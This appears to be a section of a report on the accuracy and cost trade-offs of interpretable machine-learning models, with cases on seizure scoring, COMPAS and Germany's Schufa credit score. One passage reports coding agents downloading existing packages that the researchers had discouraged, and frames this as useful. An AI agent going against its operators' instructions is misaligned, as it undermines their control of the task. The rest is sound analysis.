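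Burning Cost uses this finding to question whether insurers need XGBoost. The finding is only weak support for that argument, because XGBoost uses boosted trees rather than a neural network. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. An additive model could therefore tie with a network and still lose to boosted trees. A result of "no significant difference" also doesn't rule out a real difference, since it could, for example, be compatible with anything from 5% worse to 5% better.

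According to the same work, additive models do badly on data where the outcome depends mostly on combinations of several columns. Experiments by Koike (2026), in *BAM*, show that this can matter a lot or very little. Koike argues that the two-way terms in models such as EBMs often have contours too irregular for anyone to check against what experts know. His alternative, BAM, adds up simple terms, each a single hill or valley over two columns. The table gives results for hourly bicycle rentals, where lower is better, and for a diabetes survey, where higher is better.

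| Model | Rentals: typical error per hour | Diabetes: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM with one curve per column | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| BAM with 15 terms | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with curves and pairs | 49.4 | 0.831 |

On the rental data, an EBM without pairs has twice the error of one with pairs, presumably because the busy hours differ between working days and weekends. A model with pairs but only simple shapes has an error about a third higher than the full EBM's. On the diabetes data, all four models score within 0.007 of each other, so logistic regression would be adequate. Koike left most of the rival methods on their default settings, so tuning might change some of these differences, but it is unlikely to make an additive model without pairs match the full EBM on the rental data.

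### Pretrained models reopen the gap

Most of these studies used black-box models that are less accurate than newer ones. TabPFN and similar tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on artificial tables, are now often more accurate than boosted trees. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) says these models are increasingly popular but that researchers still understand very little about how they compute predictions.

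*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828, a difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). On the CC-18 collection, *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.872 for the second version of TabPFN and 0.851 for random forests. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for tabular foundation models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Its accuracy ranges, 85% to 88% for the foundation models and 83% to 86% for boosted trees, suggest the difference is closer to 2 points.

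Pretrained models do not win everywhere. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested a newer version, TabPFN-3, on medical data:

| Dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Seriously ill patients (SUPPORT2) | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.759 | 0.792 |

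The older method performs better by about 0.03 on the two intensive care datasets. The differences on the diabetes and heart data are smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

These comparisons are all between black boxes. The best direct evidence about interpretable models is the test by Eisenberg and colleagues described earlier, in which TabICLv2 beat EBMs by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points on four collections of datasets. The average gap is about 3.5 points when every dataset counts equally. The training sets had at most 1,600 rows, and pretrained models may have less of an advantage on bigger tables.

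Boosted trees also trail the pretrained models, by about 2 or 3 points, so much of the gap between EBMs and TabICLv2 seems to come from pretraining, and only a point or so from the restriction to additive models. This is a rough inference, because the studies used different datasets and sometimes different measures. Someone choosing a model may care only that the most accurate one available is still a few points ahead, but the source of the gap suggests that interpretable models could catch up if they could also use pretraining. Miftachov and colleagues, among others, have tried this, though most of the network in their models remains a black box.

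The industry research site AIMultiple tested several of the newest pretrained models against four older methods and found that none of the older ones came first on any dataset. Logistic regression was the best of the older methods on a table of employees' requests for access to Amazon's systems, with an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.898 for a pretrained model called LimiX-2. One column in that table has 7,518 different values, so if the logistic regression had a coefficient for each value, it had too many for anyone to follow.

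### Photographs, short models and expensive mistakes

The case for black boxes is strongest for images, sound and text, because a single pixel or point in a recording means almost nothing alone, and a model has to combine thousands of them to get anything useful for a rule. INSEAD Knowledge, which otherwise favours simple models, accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for recognising faces, diagnosing patients from scans or running a system like ChatGPT.

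Rudin and colleagues dispute this for images. They cite several networks that they say gain substantial interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks. These include prototype networks and concept bottlenecks, in which a person can follow the last step but not the layers that produce the similarities or concepts. Their results are good evidence that making the last step readable reduces accuracy little, but they don't show how much accuracy a network would lose if a person could follow all of it. For language, the closest attempt at such a network is the sparse transformer, which needs far more computing to match an ordinary model and is still very small.

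Some tabular datasets have the same problem as images. In Elhadri and colleagues' tests on hand-gesture data, XGBoost's macro F1 was 0.19 higher than a decision tree's, a much bigger difference than any of the averages above. This may be because a gesture shows up in a combination of measurements rather than in any single one.

A model simple enough for a person to remember may be too coarse for its purpose. A decision tree with seven leaves can give only seven estimates of risk. If a hospital has 20 places in a follow-up programme and 60 patients in the highest-risk leaf, it can't use the tree to choose among them. A scoring system makes finer distinctions, and an additive model makes even finer ones, but both are harder to remember than the tree.

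A small loss of accuracy matters more when a model makes more decisions. In a screening programme for a million people, losing one percentage point means 10,000 more wrong results. When the outcome is rare, a small difference in accuracy can also mean a large difference in usefulness. If one payment in 200 is fraudulent, a model that never reports fraud is right 99.5% of the time, and a perfect model would be only half a percentage point more accurate.

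Relative figures can make a loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. Suppose predictive power means the improvement over always guessing the most common outcome. If that guess is wrong 40% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of the improvement is wrong 13% of the time, so it makes 30% more mistakes than the complex model.

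Organisations with little data often cannot tell whether an interpretable model is a percentage point less accurate than the alternative. If two models disagree on 10% of cases, the standard error of the measured difference in their accuracy is roughly √(0.10/n), where n is the number of test cases. A one-point gap is twice the standard error only when there are about 4,000 test cases. In Koike's test on 712 Titanic passengers, the AUC of each additive model varied by about 0.04 between different parts of the data, while the best and worst of these models differed by only 0.025.

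### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model to compare against. An interpretable model can tie with COMPAS, lose narrowly to XGBoost and lose by several points to TabICLv2. Weak baselines can favour either side. Rudin complains that people judge interpretable models by CART, which is four decades old, while some of the studies that defend interpretable models compare them with small neural networks or leave out boosted trees. Billa and colleagues add that many comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, which can unintentionally bias the results towards that method. This concern applies to BAM and to the test by Eisenberg and colleagues.

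Researchers also disagree about which models are interpretable. Kruschel and colleagues count an EBM with dozens of curves and two-way terms as fully interpretable. Koike thinks the two-way terms are too complicated for that, and under the limit of seven the model would not qualify at all. On the rental data, the error is 49, 66 or more than 99, depending on the definition. Researchers who report that interpretable models lose no accuracy have usually chosen a broad definition, and their result holds only for readers who can use such a model.

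Studies also differ in the datasets they use. Koike used six, Zschech and colleagues 12, and Kruschel and colleagues 20. Billa and colleagues criticise the reliance on small, hand-picked collections. They found no stable ranking among interpretable classification methods, so a different selection of datasets can produce a different winner. The accuracy gap between black boxes and interpretable models is probably just as sensitive to the selection, because a few datasets with very large gaps can dominate an average.

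Finally, benchmarks start from data that someone has already cleaned. The study of 90 tables excluded every table with missing values, and Billa and colleagues deleted incomplete rows and columns. Rudin's manhole project made its largest gains before that point, by using readable models to find problems in the records. A benchmark on a fixed table doesn't measure this advantage. The advantage may not last, since an analyst could use a readable model to repair the data and then train a black box on the result. None of the benchmarks above tested this, and doing so would be expensive because every dataset would need experts who know where its numbers came from.

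### The size of the gap for each kind of data

The evidence supports different figures for different data, and each depends on the models compared.

| Data | Interpretable model | Compared with | Supported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy tables with meaningful columns, such as rearrest or loan records | short rule list or simple credit model | standard machine learning | about 0 to 1 percentage point |
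| Mixed collections of tables | tree, rules or formula with at most seven parts | random forest, support vector machine or small neural network | some loss on about 69% of tables, mostly small but very large on a few |
| Mixed collections of tables | additive model | neural network | no consistent loss |
| Mixed collections of tables, up to 1,600 training rows | EBM | pretrained model | 1.4 to 5.1 points on average, depending on the collection |
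| Tables where columns act in combination, such as bicycle rentals | one curve per column | the same kind of model with pairs | up to twice the error |
| Images | network with a readable last step | ordinary network | little or none, according to Rudin and colleagues |
| Images, sound and text | model that a person can follow throughout | ordinary network | probably large, but nobody has a reliable figure |

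## What it takes to build an interpretable model: skill, software and computing

Step 3 of the argument from training cost is that harder training takes more computing and skill, and step 4 is that needing them excludes people. For tabular data, the computing is too cheap to exclude many. Trying all seven classification methods in Billa and colleagues' benchmark on one dataset takes at most 49 hours on a single processor core. If renting a core costs five cents an hour, the total is $2.45, about what an analyst on $50 an hour earns in three minutes.

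In language modelling, however, a sparse transformer needs at least 100 times as much computing as an ordinary one of the same ability, so only a well-funded laboratory could train a large one. But a small organisation could not have trained a large ordinary model either. The extra computing therefore excludes only those in between, such as a university group that can pay for a small ordinary model but not for 100 times as much computing. For everyone else, whether interpretability limits access depends on skill.

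### The knowledge an interpretable model needs

Rudin argues that an interpretable model needs people who know the field to define what counts as interpretable there and to construct the features. A hospital's raw table might list every admission with a date and a code for the reason. A small decision tree can't make much use of thousands of codes, but it can use a column such as "emergency admissions in the past year". Whoever constructs that column has to know that planned admissions, such as those for chemotherapy, do little to predict whether a patient will return unexpectedly. Someone also has to ask the nurses whether they will calculate the risk on paper or read it from a screen, because this affects how small the model must be.

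Rudin claims that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models, but she gives no figures. She blames this partly on education, since researchers learn deep learning but not interpretable machine learning, and partly on toolkits that offered little help when she was writing, though both can change.

Rudin also concedes that a black box is much easier to build when the data are clean, complete and free of confounding (hidden factors that distort the apparent effect of a feature). Few organisations have such data. With messy data, a black box is easier partly because the analyst can skip the troubleshooting, which leaves the faults in the model. One neural network she describes had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs.

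### What practitioners spend their time on

Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies in banking, healthcare, transport and other industries for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). The interviews predate today's coding assistants, but they describe the work in detail. Much of it consisted of meetings, and it started before any model existed. One data scientist in finance went through the list of columns with the client and asked which ones could plausibly affect the outcome. Some teams in regulated industries wrote a "model white paper" with their auditors, explaining each feature and why using it would not break the law.

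A doctor who built hospital models described having feedback meetings about every three weeks. That is about nine meetings over six months, or 18 hours of doctors' time if two doctors attend each meeting for an hour. This is a noticeable amount of time for a clinic, but far less than the 556 hours in the earlier example of labelling X-rays with concepts.

The meetings also require someone who can turn what people say into a constraint. One head of machine learning realised that many of her users' expectations were about the direction of an effect. For example, better grades or test scores should never count against an applicant. Her team could build this in as a monotonicity constraint and promise users that the model would always satisfy it. Several standard packages let an analyst set such a constraint in one line of code, so the scarce skill was recognising what the users wanted. Another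 team found that doctors wanted a few features they could act on rather than a ranking of 200, and choosing those few took several discussions.

### From a raw table to approval

Much of this work is necessary for a black-box model too. The table follows the hospital's model from raw data to daily use, based on the practices Hong and colleagues describe and the constraints discussed earlier.

| Stage | Any careful project | Extra for an interpretable model | Extra for a black box with explanations |
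|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | define the outcome; ask doctors what affects it | agree who must be able to follow the model, and how small it must be | agree who needs explanations, and of what |
| Preparing data | correct errors; drop facts that nobody knows at prediction time | construct columns that readers recognise | little |
| Training | set aside test cases; compare methods | compare several size limits; perhaps run an exact search | little |
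| Checking | try typical and unusual patients | have doctors read the model and object to it | choose an explanation method and test whether it is faithful |
| Approval | document the columns, tests and known weaknesses | show the auditors the model | defend both the model and the explanations |
| Use | watch for changes in patients and records | check that each new version is still readable | check the explanations again for each new version |

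An interpretable model needs extra work mostly before and during training, whereas a black box needs it mostly afterwards, when someone asks for an explanation. Counting only the work done by the end of training therefore makes the black box look like less work. It does take less work overall if nobody ever asks for an explanation, but that is unlikely in a bank or a hospital.

Early effort can also bring benefits later. *Transparent AI* reports that projects that set interpretability goals early were better able to match models to the needs of the people involved, and that non-technical people found additive models easier to understand. One data scientist whom Hong and colleagues interviewed gradually won the trust of his company's auditors and lawyers by explaining his models, and they then gave his team more freedom to choose which models to use.

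Explaining a black box also takes skill. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had difficulty explaining the results to end users. More than half (52.9%) had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, compared with 29.4% who cited rigorous research. According to *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), practitioners most wanted tools that explain a model after training, although mature ones already existed. The paper suggests that these tools may not suit the problems, or that practitioners may not know about them.

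This evidence does not show how many organisations are shut out. Hong and colleagues recruited people with interpretability experience through acquaintances and referrals, and Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people who had already used explanation methods. A clinic that gave up, or never started, would appear in neither study. Step 4 concerns people who could build a useful black box but not a useful interpretable model, and we cannot count them from these studies. An organisation with no analyst would struggle to build either kind of model.

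### Software and its defaults

The software has improved since Rudin complained about it. A newcomer to Python can install three free packages:

- scikit-learn, the standard library for machine learning, includes greedy trees, the lasso, logistic regression and naive Bayes.
- InterpretML provides EBMs.
- imodels collects rule lists, rule sets and small sums of trees.

All three use the same basic commands, "fit" to train a model and "predict" to apply it, so replacing a random forest with an EBM means changing a couple of lines of code. CORELS, GOSDT and STreeD, which perform an exact search, are also free.

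By default, scikit-learn keeps splitting a decision tree until it fits the training data as closely as it can. On 10,000 noisy records, the result can have more than a thousand leaves. A newcomer can therefore choose an interpretable method and still produce a model that nobody can read. Changing one setting fixes this, but the newcomer has to know that the setting matters.

Automated tools choose the type of model for the user. With AutoGluon, a free tool from Amazon, the user supplies a table and names the column to predict. By default, AutoGluon trains boosted trees, neural networks and other models, and combines their predictions into one black box. This makes a black box the easiest model for a beginner to build, but only because the designers aimed for accuracy. A similar tool could also train a small tree, a scoring system and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), and report how much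 less accurate each one is than the black box.

Packages also vary in quality, which a beginner can't easily judge. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) compares 12 interpretable methods on eight tables of data. The strongest was the paper's own rewrite of SLIPPER, a rule-learning program from 1999 that William Cohen, one of the three authors, helped invent. The version of SLIPPER in the imodels package was among the weaker methods, so someone who had tried only that version would have concluded that SLIPPER itself was weak.

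Licence fees are a minor obstacle. RiskSLIM relies on CPLEX, IBM's commercial optimisation software, which is free for universities but which hospitals and companies generally have to buy. FasterRisk doesn't need such software. The company Interpretable AI sells a program for optimal trees, but Rudin cites reports that in 2017 its trees were often no better than CART's. Those results are old, and Rudin develops free alternatives. Black boxes can cost money too. Courts pay to license COMPAS, while the CORELS rule list that matches its accuracy is free.

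### Explanation tools as an aid to training

Leblanc and Germain wrote that interpretability can make training harder. As a remedy, they propose that analysts use explanation tools during training, for instance to decide which features to remove, and then fit an interpretable model to the remaining features.

The earlier example of the two medicines shows how this could work. Greedy training failed there because it started with the nurse's guess. Suppose the analyst trains a black box that learns the correct rule, then applies SHAP. This popular method divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. For a patient who takes only one medicine, the prediction is 100% and the average is 50%. In its usual form, SHAP gives 25 points to each medicine's column and none to the nurse's guess, so the analyst removes the guess and runs CART again. Neither medicine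 looks useful on its own, but CART now has to split on one of them first, and splitting on the other then classifies every patient correctly.

Leblanc and Germain did not test the proposal, and their own criticisms of explanation tools apply to it. They point out that TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models made of trees, can give credit to features that have no effect on the prediction. Credit can also be split among overlapping columns. If a table contains five near-copies of its most important column, a black box may rely a little on each, so each gets about a fifth of the credit a single column would get. An analyst who removes the columns with the least credit could then lose all five.

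Faster search programs are a more direct solution. SPLIT also solves the medicine example, and does so without a black box. Exact programs now find more accurate trees than CART at the same depth, although Leblanc and Germain call CART state of the art for training decision trees. Neither remedy deals with the main expense, because someone still has to construct the columns and find out what the readers can follow.

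### Language models that write the rules

A language model might supply some of the missing expertise, because it has read a great deal about medicine, credit and most other fields. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a program called CLIPPER, which builds a set of rules one at a time:

1. It draws a sample of up to 100 training cases, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly.
2. It asks a language model to write one rule for these cases as a short piece of Python code, such as "over 70 and admitted at least twice in the past year".
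3. It tests the rule on the whole training set, and keeps it only if it helps more than adjusting the default prediction.
4. It gives the rule a number of points, changes the weights of the cases, and starts again.

Leaving out a tiny correction that prevents division by zero, the points for a rule are

½ ln(p/q)

where p is the total weight of the cases that match the rule and have the outcome, and q is the total weight of those that match but don't have it. Suppose all patients have equal weights, and a rule matches 20 who returned to hospital and 5 who did not. The rule gets ½ ln 4, or about 0.69 points. CLIPPER then halves the weights of the 20 and doubles those of the 5, so both groups have the same total weight in the next round.

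To make a prediction, a person adds the points of every matching rule to a default score and checks whether the total is positive. The finished model no longer needs the language model. The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version of CLIPPER and the amount of data.

CLIPPER was competitive with the best conventional programs on tabular data. With 1,200 training cases and both programs limited to samples of 100, CLIPPER was wrong on 22.5% of new cases and SLIPPER on 23.4%. SLIPPER did better when it could search all the training cases. CLIPPER mostly overtook it again when the prompt also listed the best single condition for each column, but SLIPPER was still ahead with 2,000 cases. CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text. Using the presence of particular words and 750 training examples, it was wrong 16.4% of the time and SLIPPER 26.0%.

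To test whether the language model was using outside knowledge, Kumar and colleagues replaced the column and category names with meaningless ones. With 250 training cases, the average error on the tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, so the names helped a little. Some of that help may have come from the model having seen these well-known public tables in training, rather than from knowledge of medicine or credit. On a text dataset whose labels appeared after the language model was trained, CLIPPER still beat SLIPPER, with an error of 6.9% against 8.4%. This suggests that CLIPPER's advantage on text doesn't depend on the model having seen the labels, but it is weaker evidence about tables.

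A run of CLIPPER cost about four cents with an inexpensive language model. The researchers also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, language models that can write and run programs by themselves. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did about as well as CLIPPER when they used the strongest models, but those runs typically cost between $0.39 and $1.02. With the weakest models, agents were 3 to 4 points worse than CLIPPER using the same models. Several agents tried to download existing programs for learning interpretable models. The researchers had discouraged this because they wanted to test the agents' own rules, but it would be an advantage for a small organisation, since an agent that knows which packages exist could help with the lack of knowledge that *Trustworthy AI in practice* suspected.

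Other projects use the language model differently. According to Kumar and colleagues, FeatLLM uses one to construct features, but it typically produces 200 rules per class, which is too many for most readers to follow, and a separate program combines them. In *Talking Trees* (2025), agents build decision trees from the data, descriptions of the columns and informal advice. An expert can ask them in plain language to give more weight to fairness or to handle missing data in a particular way. The single trees did not outperform black-box foundation models.

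In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent new kinds of interpretable model. One of them, HingeEBM, predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, averaging 0.19 to TabPFN's 0.16 on a ranking scaled from 0 (best) to 1. It also passed 71% of the interpretability tests, compared with 17% for TabPFN. However, a language model took those tests rather than a person. It read a printed description of each model and answered questions about it, such as what the model would predict for given inputs. A language model may be able to follow a page of coefficients that a nurse could not, so the scores are weak evidence that people can interpret the models.

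### The missing trial with non-experts

Kumar and colleagues, like Singh and colleagues, mainly measured what agents can do on their own, but they also mention a case of people working with agents. When the research organisation METR investigated an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face in 2026, its researchers used AI agents to help design simple text patterns for classifying messages. But these researchers were specialists who could tell when a pattern was wrong.

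Testing whether agents make interpretable models easier to build would require participants with no training in machine learning. Clinic managers, for example, could build a model from their own records, some with an agent and some with ordinary software. The researchers would then measure how accurate the models were, whether the clinics' nurses could understand them, and whether the managers noticed errors planted in the data. Neither study included such a trial.

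The benchmarks also leave out much of the work that Rudin assigns to experts. Someone has already chosen and named the columns in their tables, so an agent never has to discover that a planned chemotherapy visit looks like a readmission, or ask a nurse how many questions she has time to answer.

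## Who can use, check and challenge the finished model

Step 5 of the argument from training cost concludes that an interpretability requirement works against democratisation. Even if the requirement stops some organisations from building models, that follows only if building is the only kind of access that counts. A single organisation may build a model that thousands of people use and that affects millions. The other senses of democratisation that Seger and colleagues distinguished (use, profits and governance) mostly concern the people who use the model or are affected by it.

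### A seizure score in Texas

Anyone with a copy of a scoring system can use it without a licence, a server or an internet connection. One example is 2HELPS2B, the seizure score that Ustun and Rudin helped to build with Massachusetts General Hospital. Critically ill patients can have seizures with no visible signs, so doctors look for them with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. After the first hour of recording, they add up these points:

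- earlier seizures: 1 point
- occasional spikes of the kind seen in epilepsy: 1 point
- a repeating pattern on one side of the brain, or separate ones on both sides: 1 point
- extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern: 1 point
- most kinds of repeating pattern, if faster than two per second: 1 point
- very brief rhythmic bursts that may be seizures: 2 points

The total determines how long to keep recording: 1 hour for no points, 12 hours for one, 24 hours for two, and at least 24 hours for more than two.

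*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes three hospital campuses in Texas that added the score to their EEG reports in January 2025. The campuses had 12 EEG machines between them, and doctors were monitoring many low-risk patients for longer than necessary. The paper reports that monitoring time for patients with two points or fewer fell by 22.5%, short of the 30% target. But that figure matches the drop from December, the highest month, to February, the lowest. Across all the low-risk patients in the data, average monitoring time fell from 26.6 hours to 22.6, or about 15%.

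The score separated the patients well. After the change, all 18 patients who had seizures during monitoring had scored above two, and none of the 101 low-risk patients in the analysis had a seizure. But this was a small before-and-after study without a comparison group, and shorter recordings can miss later seizures.

The Texas doctors entered the score through a template in the hospital's electronic records, so their use of it isn't evidence that doctors calculate it on paper, although the arithmetic would be the same. The score also depends on expensive equipment. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* notes that continuous EEG needs specialised machines and trained staff that not every hospital has. CHADS₂, the stroke score described earlier, needs only facts from the patient's medical history.

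Once a score is published, other hospitals can also test it on their own patients without asking permission. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* cites several such tests of 2HELPS2B.

### Paying once and using many times

The cost of building a model falls once, while the cost of using it recurs with every prediction. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will return to hospital. It can have a scoring system built for $12,000, mostly in staff time, or subscribe to a black-box service that costs $2,000 to set up and $1 per patient. A nurse's time to add up the score costs 20 cents. The score pays for itself after

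(12,000 − 2,000) / (1.00 − 0.20) = 12,500 patients

A clinic with 2,000 patients a year would need more than six years to reach that number, and by then its patients and treatments might have changed so much that it needed a new score. If 20 clinics of the same size shared the score, together they would reach the number in under four months. Each clinic would still have to check the score against its own records, because a score that works in a city hospital may fail in a rural one.

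The break-even point also depends on accuracy. If the score makes one more mistake per 100 patients than the service does, and each mistake costs $50, the saving per patient falls from 80 cents to 30 and the break-even point rises to about 33,000 patients. If each mistake costs $80 or more, the score never pays for itself.

The calculation also depends on the $1 fee. A clinic that trains its own random forest pays almost nothing per prediction, since a laptop can make thousands of predictions a second. So an interpretable model for tabular data saves users money mainly by avoiding the seller's fee, and far less by reducing computing.

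### What an outsider can check

A defendant assessed with the rule list that CORELS found for the Florida data can check the prediction without help. The list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. Suppose the court's records show that he is 30 and has four. If one of the four belongs to another man with the same name, correcting the record changes the prediction, and his lawyer can show this to the judge in a minute.

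With COMPAS, which is no more accurate on these data, the lawyer can see the score but can't calculate what it would be with the error corrected. The lawyer also has more than 130 entries to check. The secrecy causes problems for judges too. Rudin reports that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A judge with the rule list can see at once that the list doesn't include the charge.

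A researcher can check more, because the CORELS code and the Florida records are public. Anyone can use them to count how often the rule list is wrong for women, older people or any other group the records identify, and to propose a better list.

Someone who suspects a fault in a paid black-box service can submit invented cases and check the results. If the service uses 20 yes/no facts, there are 1,048,576 possible cases, so testing them all at $1 each would cost over a million dollars. An auditor would test a sample instead, which can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, and the owner may change the model the next day. Many services don't allow such tests.

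During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air quality estimates from a company called BreezoMeter. The company's model rated the air as good while several other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Rudin says that because the model was secret, the public will never find out what went wrong.

A published model can still be unfair. The first rule in the CORELS list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no criminal record, but the list predicts no arrest for a woman of the same age with no record. Everyone can see the rule and object to it, but a court could keep using it anyway. Readers also can't tell from the list whether the training data were sound. If the police arrest people in some neighbourhoods more readily than in others, a model of arrests will reproduce that pattern even if every rule looks reasonable.

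People may also misjudge or disregard a model they can read. In Texas, doctors still monitored patients with no points for an average of 16.4 hours, although the score recommended one hour. Valaparla and colleagues found that many of the longest recordings were of patients with brain damage after cardiac arrest, and doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge these patients' chance of recovery. The study can't separate such cases from those in which doctors didn't trust the score.

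### A credit score that people can add up

Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, now uses a readable model to score almost the country's entire adult population. The private company has data on more than 68 million people, and landlords, banks and phone companies use its scores to decide whom to accept. On 17 March 2026, it replaced a score based on about 250 pieces of data with one based on 12 criteria, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. The new score is a sum of points, from 100 to 999, and Schufa calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

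Consumers can look up the points for each criterion. According to taz's *Die Schufa will neu punkten*, a person gets 66 points for taking out no instalment loans in the past 12 months, 48 for taking out one and 32 for two. Schufa's *criteria inquiries outside banking sector* lists up to 99 points for few recent enquiries from shops, phone companies and similar businesses, and none for four or more. A clean payment record is worth 264 points. A person who settles an overdue debt gets 100 points for this criterion at first and 152 after two years, which is still 112 fewer than for a clean record.

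Seeing the points behind a credit score makes some errors easy to find. If Schufa has recorded the same loan twice, the consumer can see that the mistake lowers their score by 16 points and ask for a correction. But consumers still can't tell whether the points are justified. Someone might conclude that keeping an old credit card makes a person more reliable, when the card's age may only be correlated with other things that do.

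Consumers can also read the score correctly and still not know why a bank turned them down. In September 2026, *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*, by Hampel and Heck, reported that Schufa had for months given the impression that there would be only one score. Their investigation for the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR found a separate mortgage score that consumers could not see in the company's app. The mortgage score is used about 300 times a week, compared with about 300,000 for the open score, according to *Bericht*, a news summary of the investigation.

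Perhaps more importantly, a few large clients also buy summaries of people's debts, such as the number and total value of their loans, and feed them into their own risk models. Schufa replies in wallstreet-online's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* that consumers can see the data behind these summaries and that the banks decide for themselves how to use them. Schufa has also promised to publish the mortgage score's criteria once that score becomes relevant to consumers, and expects the open score to account for about 80% of its credit scores by the end of 2028.

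Both sides may be right, but a requirement that covers only the credit bureau's score still gives people little ability to challenge a bank's decision if the bank combines that interpretable score with other data in a secret model. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, devoted a report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), to complaints about how transparent and easy to understand the new score is.

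### Readable to the owner alone

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks, warned that a model's owner can also use interpretability research without giving anyone else access. Methods for understanding such models usually require access to their parameters, so when only the company has the parameters, only the company learns more from these methods. The company can also cite the research to deflect criticism. According to the report, researchers should therefore ask whether they are making models interpretable to owners and researchers or "interpretable to everyone".

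*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for tracing how a language model arrives at an answer and describing the steps in plain language. The descriptions make it easier for non-experts to inspect a model, but the method needs the model's weights and internal signals, so outsiders can use it only on open models. For a closed model, they depend on what the owner chooses to report. The paper also warns against treating the descriptions as authoritative, because they rely on another language model's judgement.

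The 2021 report also suggests that interpretability research could give people some power by providing knowledge about the large models that companies already use to evaluate them. That requires access to the model or to published findings about it, because a secret rule list would help a defendant no more than a secret neural network.

### The profit in secrecy

Rudin thinks that commercial incentives are the main obstacle to interpretable models, and the only one that can't be overcome without policy. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could copy the model onto a sheet of paper. COMPAS earns licence fees, but there is no obvious way to make money from the three rules that match it. The seller also loses nothing when a mistake harms someone, such as when a clerk's typing error keeps a man in prison for years.

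The invented clinics face a version of this problem. Together, the 20 clinics would save $32,000 a year by sharing a score that costs $10,000 more to set up than the service. But each clinic would do better to wait for another to pay for the score and then copy it. A company could build and sell the score, but the second customer could get it from the first.

Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. She expects this to appeal to academics and charitable foundations, and her own acknowledgements list funders including the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and DARPA. An association of clinics could also share the cost. Either way, access to interpretable models depends on which problems funders care about. A small retailer's inventory forecasts probably don't attract research money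 the way stroke and rearrest prediction do.

A free model removes a seller's earnings rather than spreading them more widely, so it doesn't democratise profits. Users keep the money they would have paid.

The Schufa reform complicates Rudin's argument because the company published its criteria and still sells the score. Lenders continue to pay because Schufa holds records on 68 million people, which nobody can copy from a table of points. COMPAS lacks this protection because courts already hold much of the information its rivals need. Secrecy is therefore more valuable to companies whose main asset is the formula than to those that own the data.

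Companies also defend secrecy as protection against manipulation. According to taz, Schufa used to argue that people could game its score if they knew how it worked, but it now gives them tips for improving it. Rudin's answer to the old argument is that a well-designed score should be hard to improve without becoming a better credit risk. This works for points gained by paying bills on time, but less well for points gained by delaying an instalment purchase until an older loan drops out of the 12-month window, because waiting doesn't make the buyer more reliable.

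### What the law requires

European and American law gives people rights to information and explanations but does not generally require interpretable models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person. When Rudin wrote in 2018, it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

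The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled part of this in two cases about credit scores. In December 2023, it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively (Case C-634/21). In 2025, it ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough (Case C-203/22). A lender can still use a black box, but an explanation that merely imitates its predictions looks harder to defend than it did in 2018.

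According to Mondaq, these rulings helped bring about the Schufa reform. So a duty to explain can push a company towards an interpretable model without requiring one, because a sum of 12 numbers is much easier to explain than a calculation with 250 inputs. The limits of the duty were still in dispute in October 2026, when ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice was examining how much Schufa had to tell people about its calculation.

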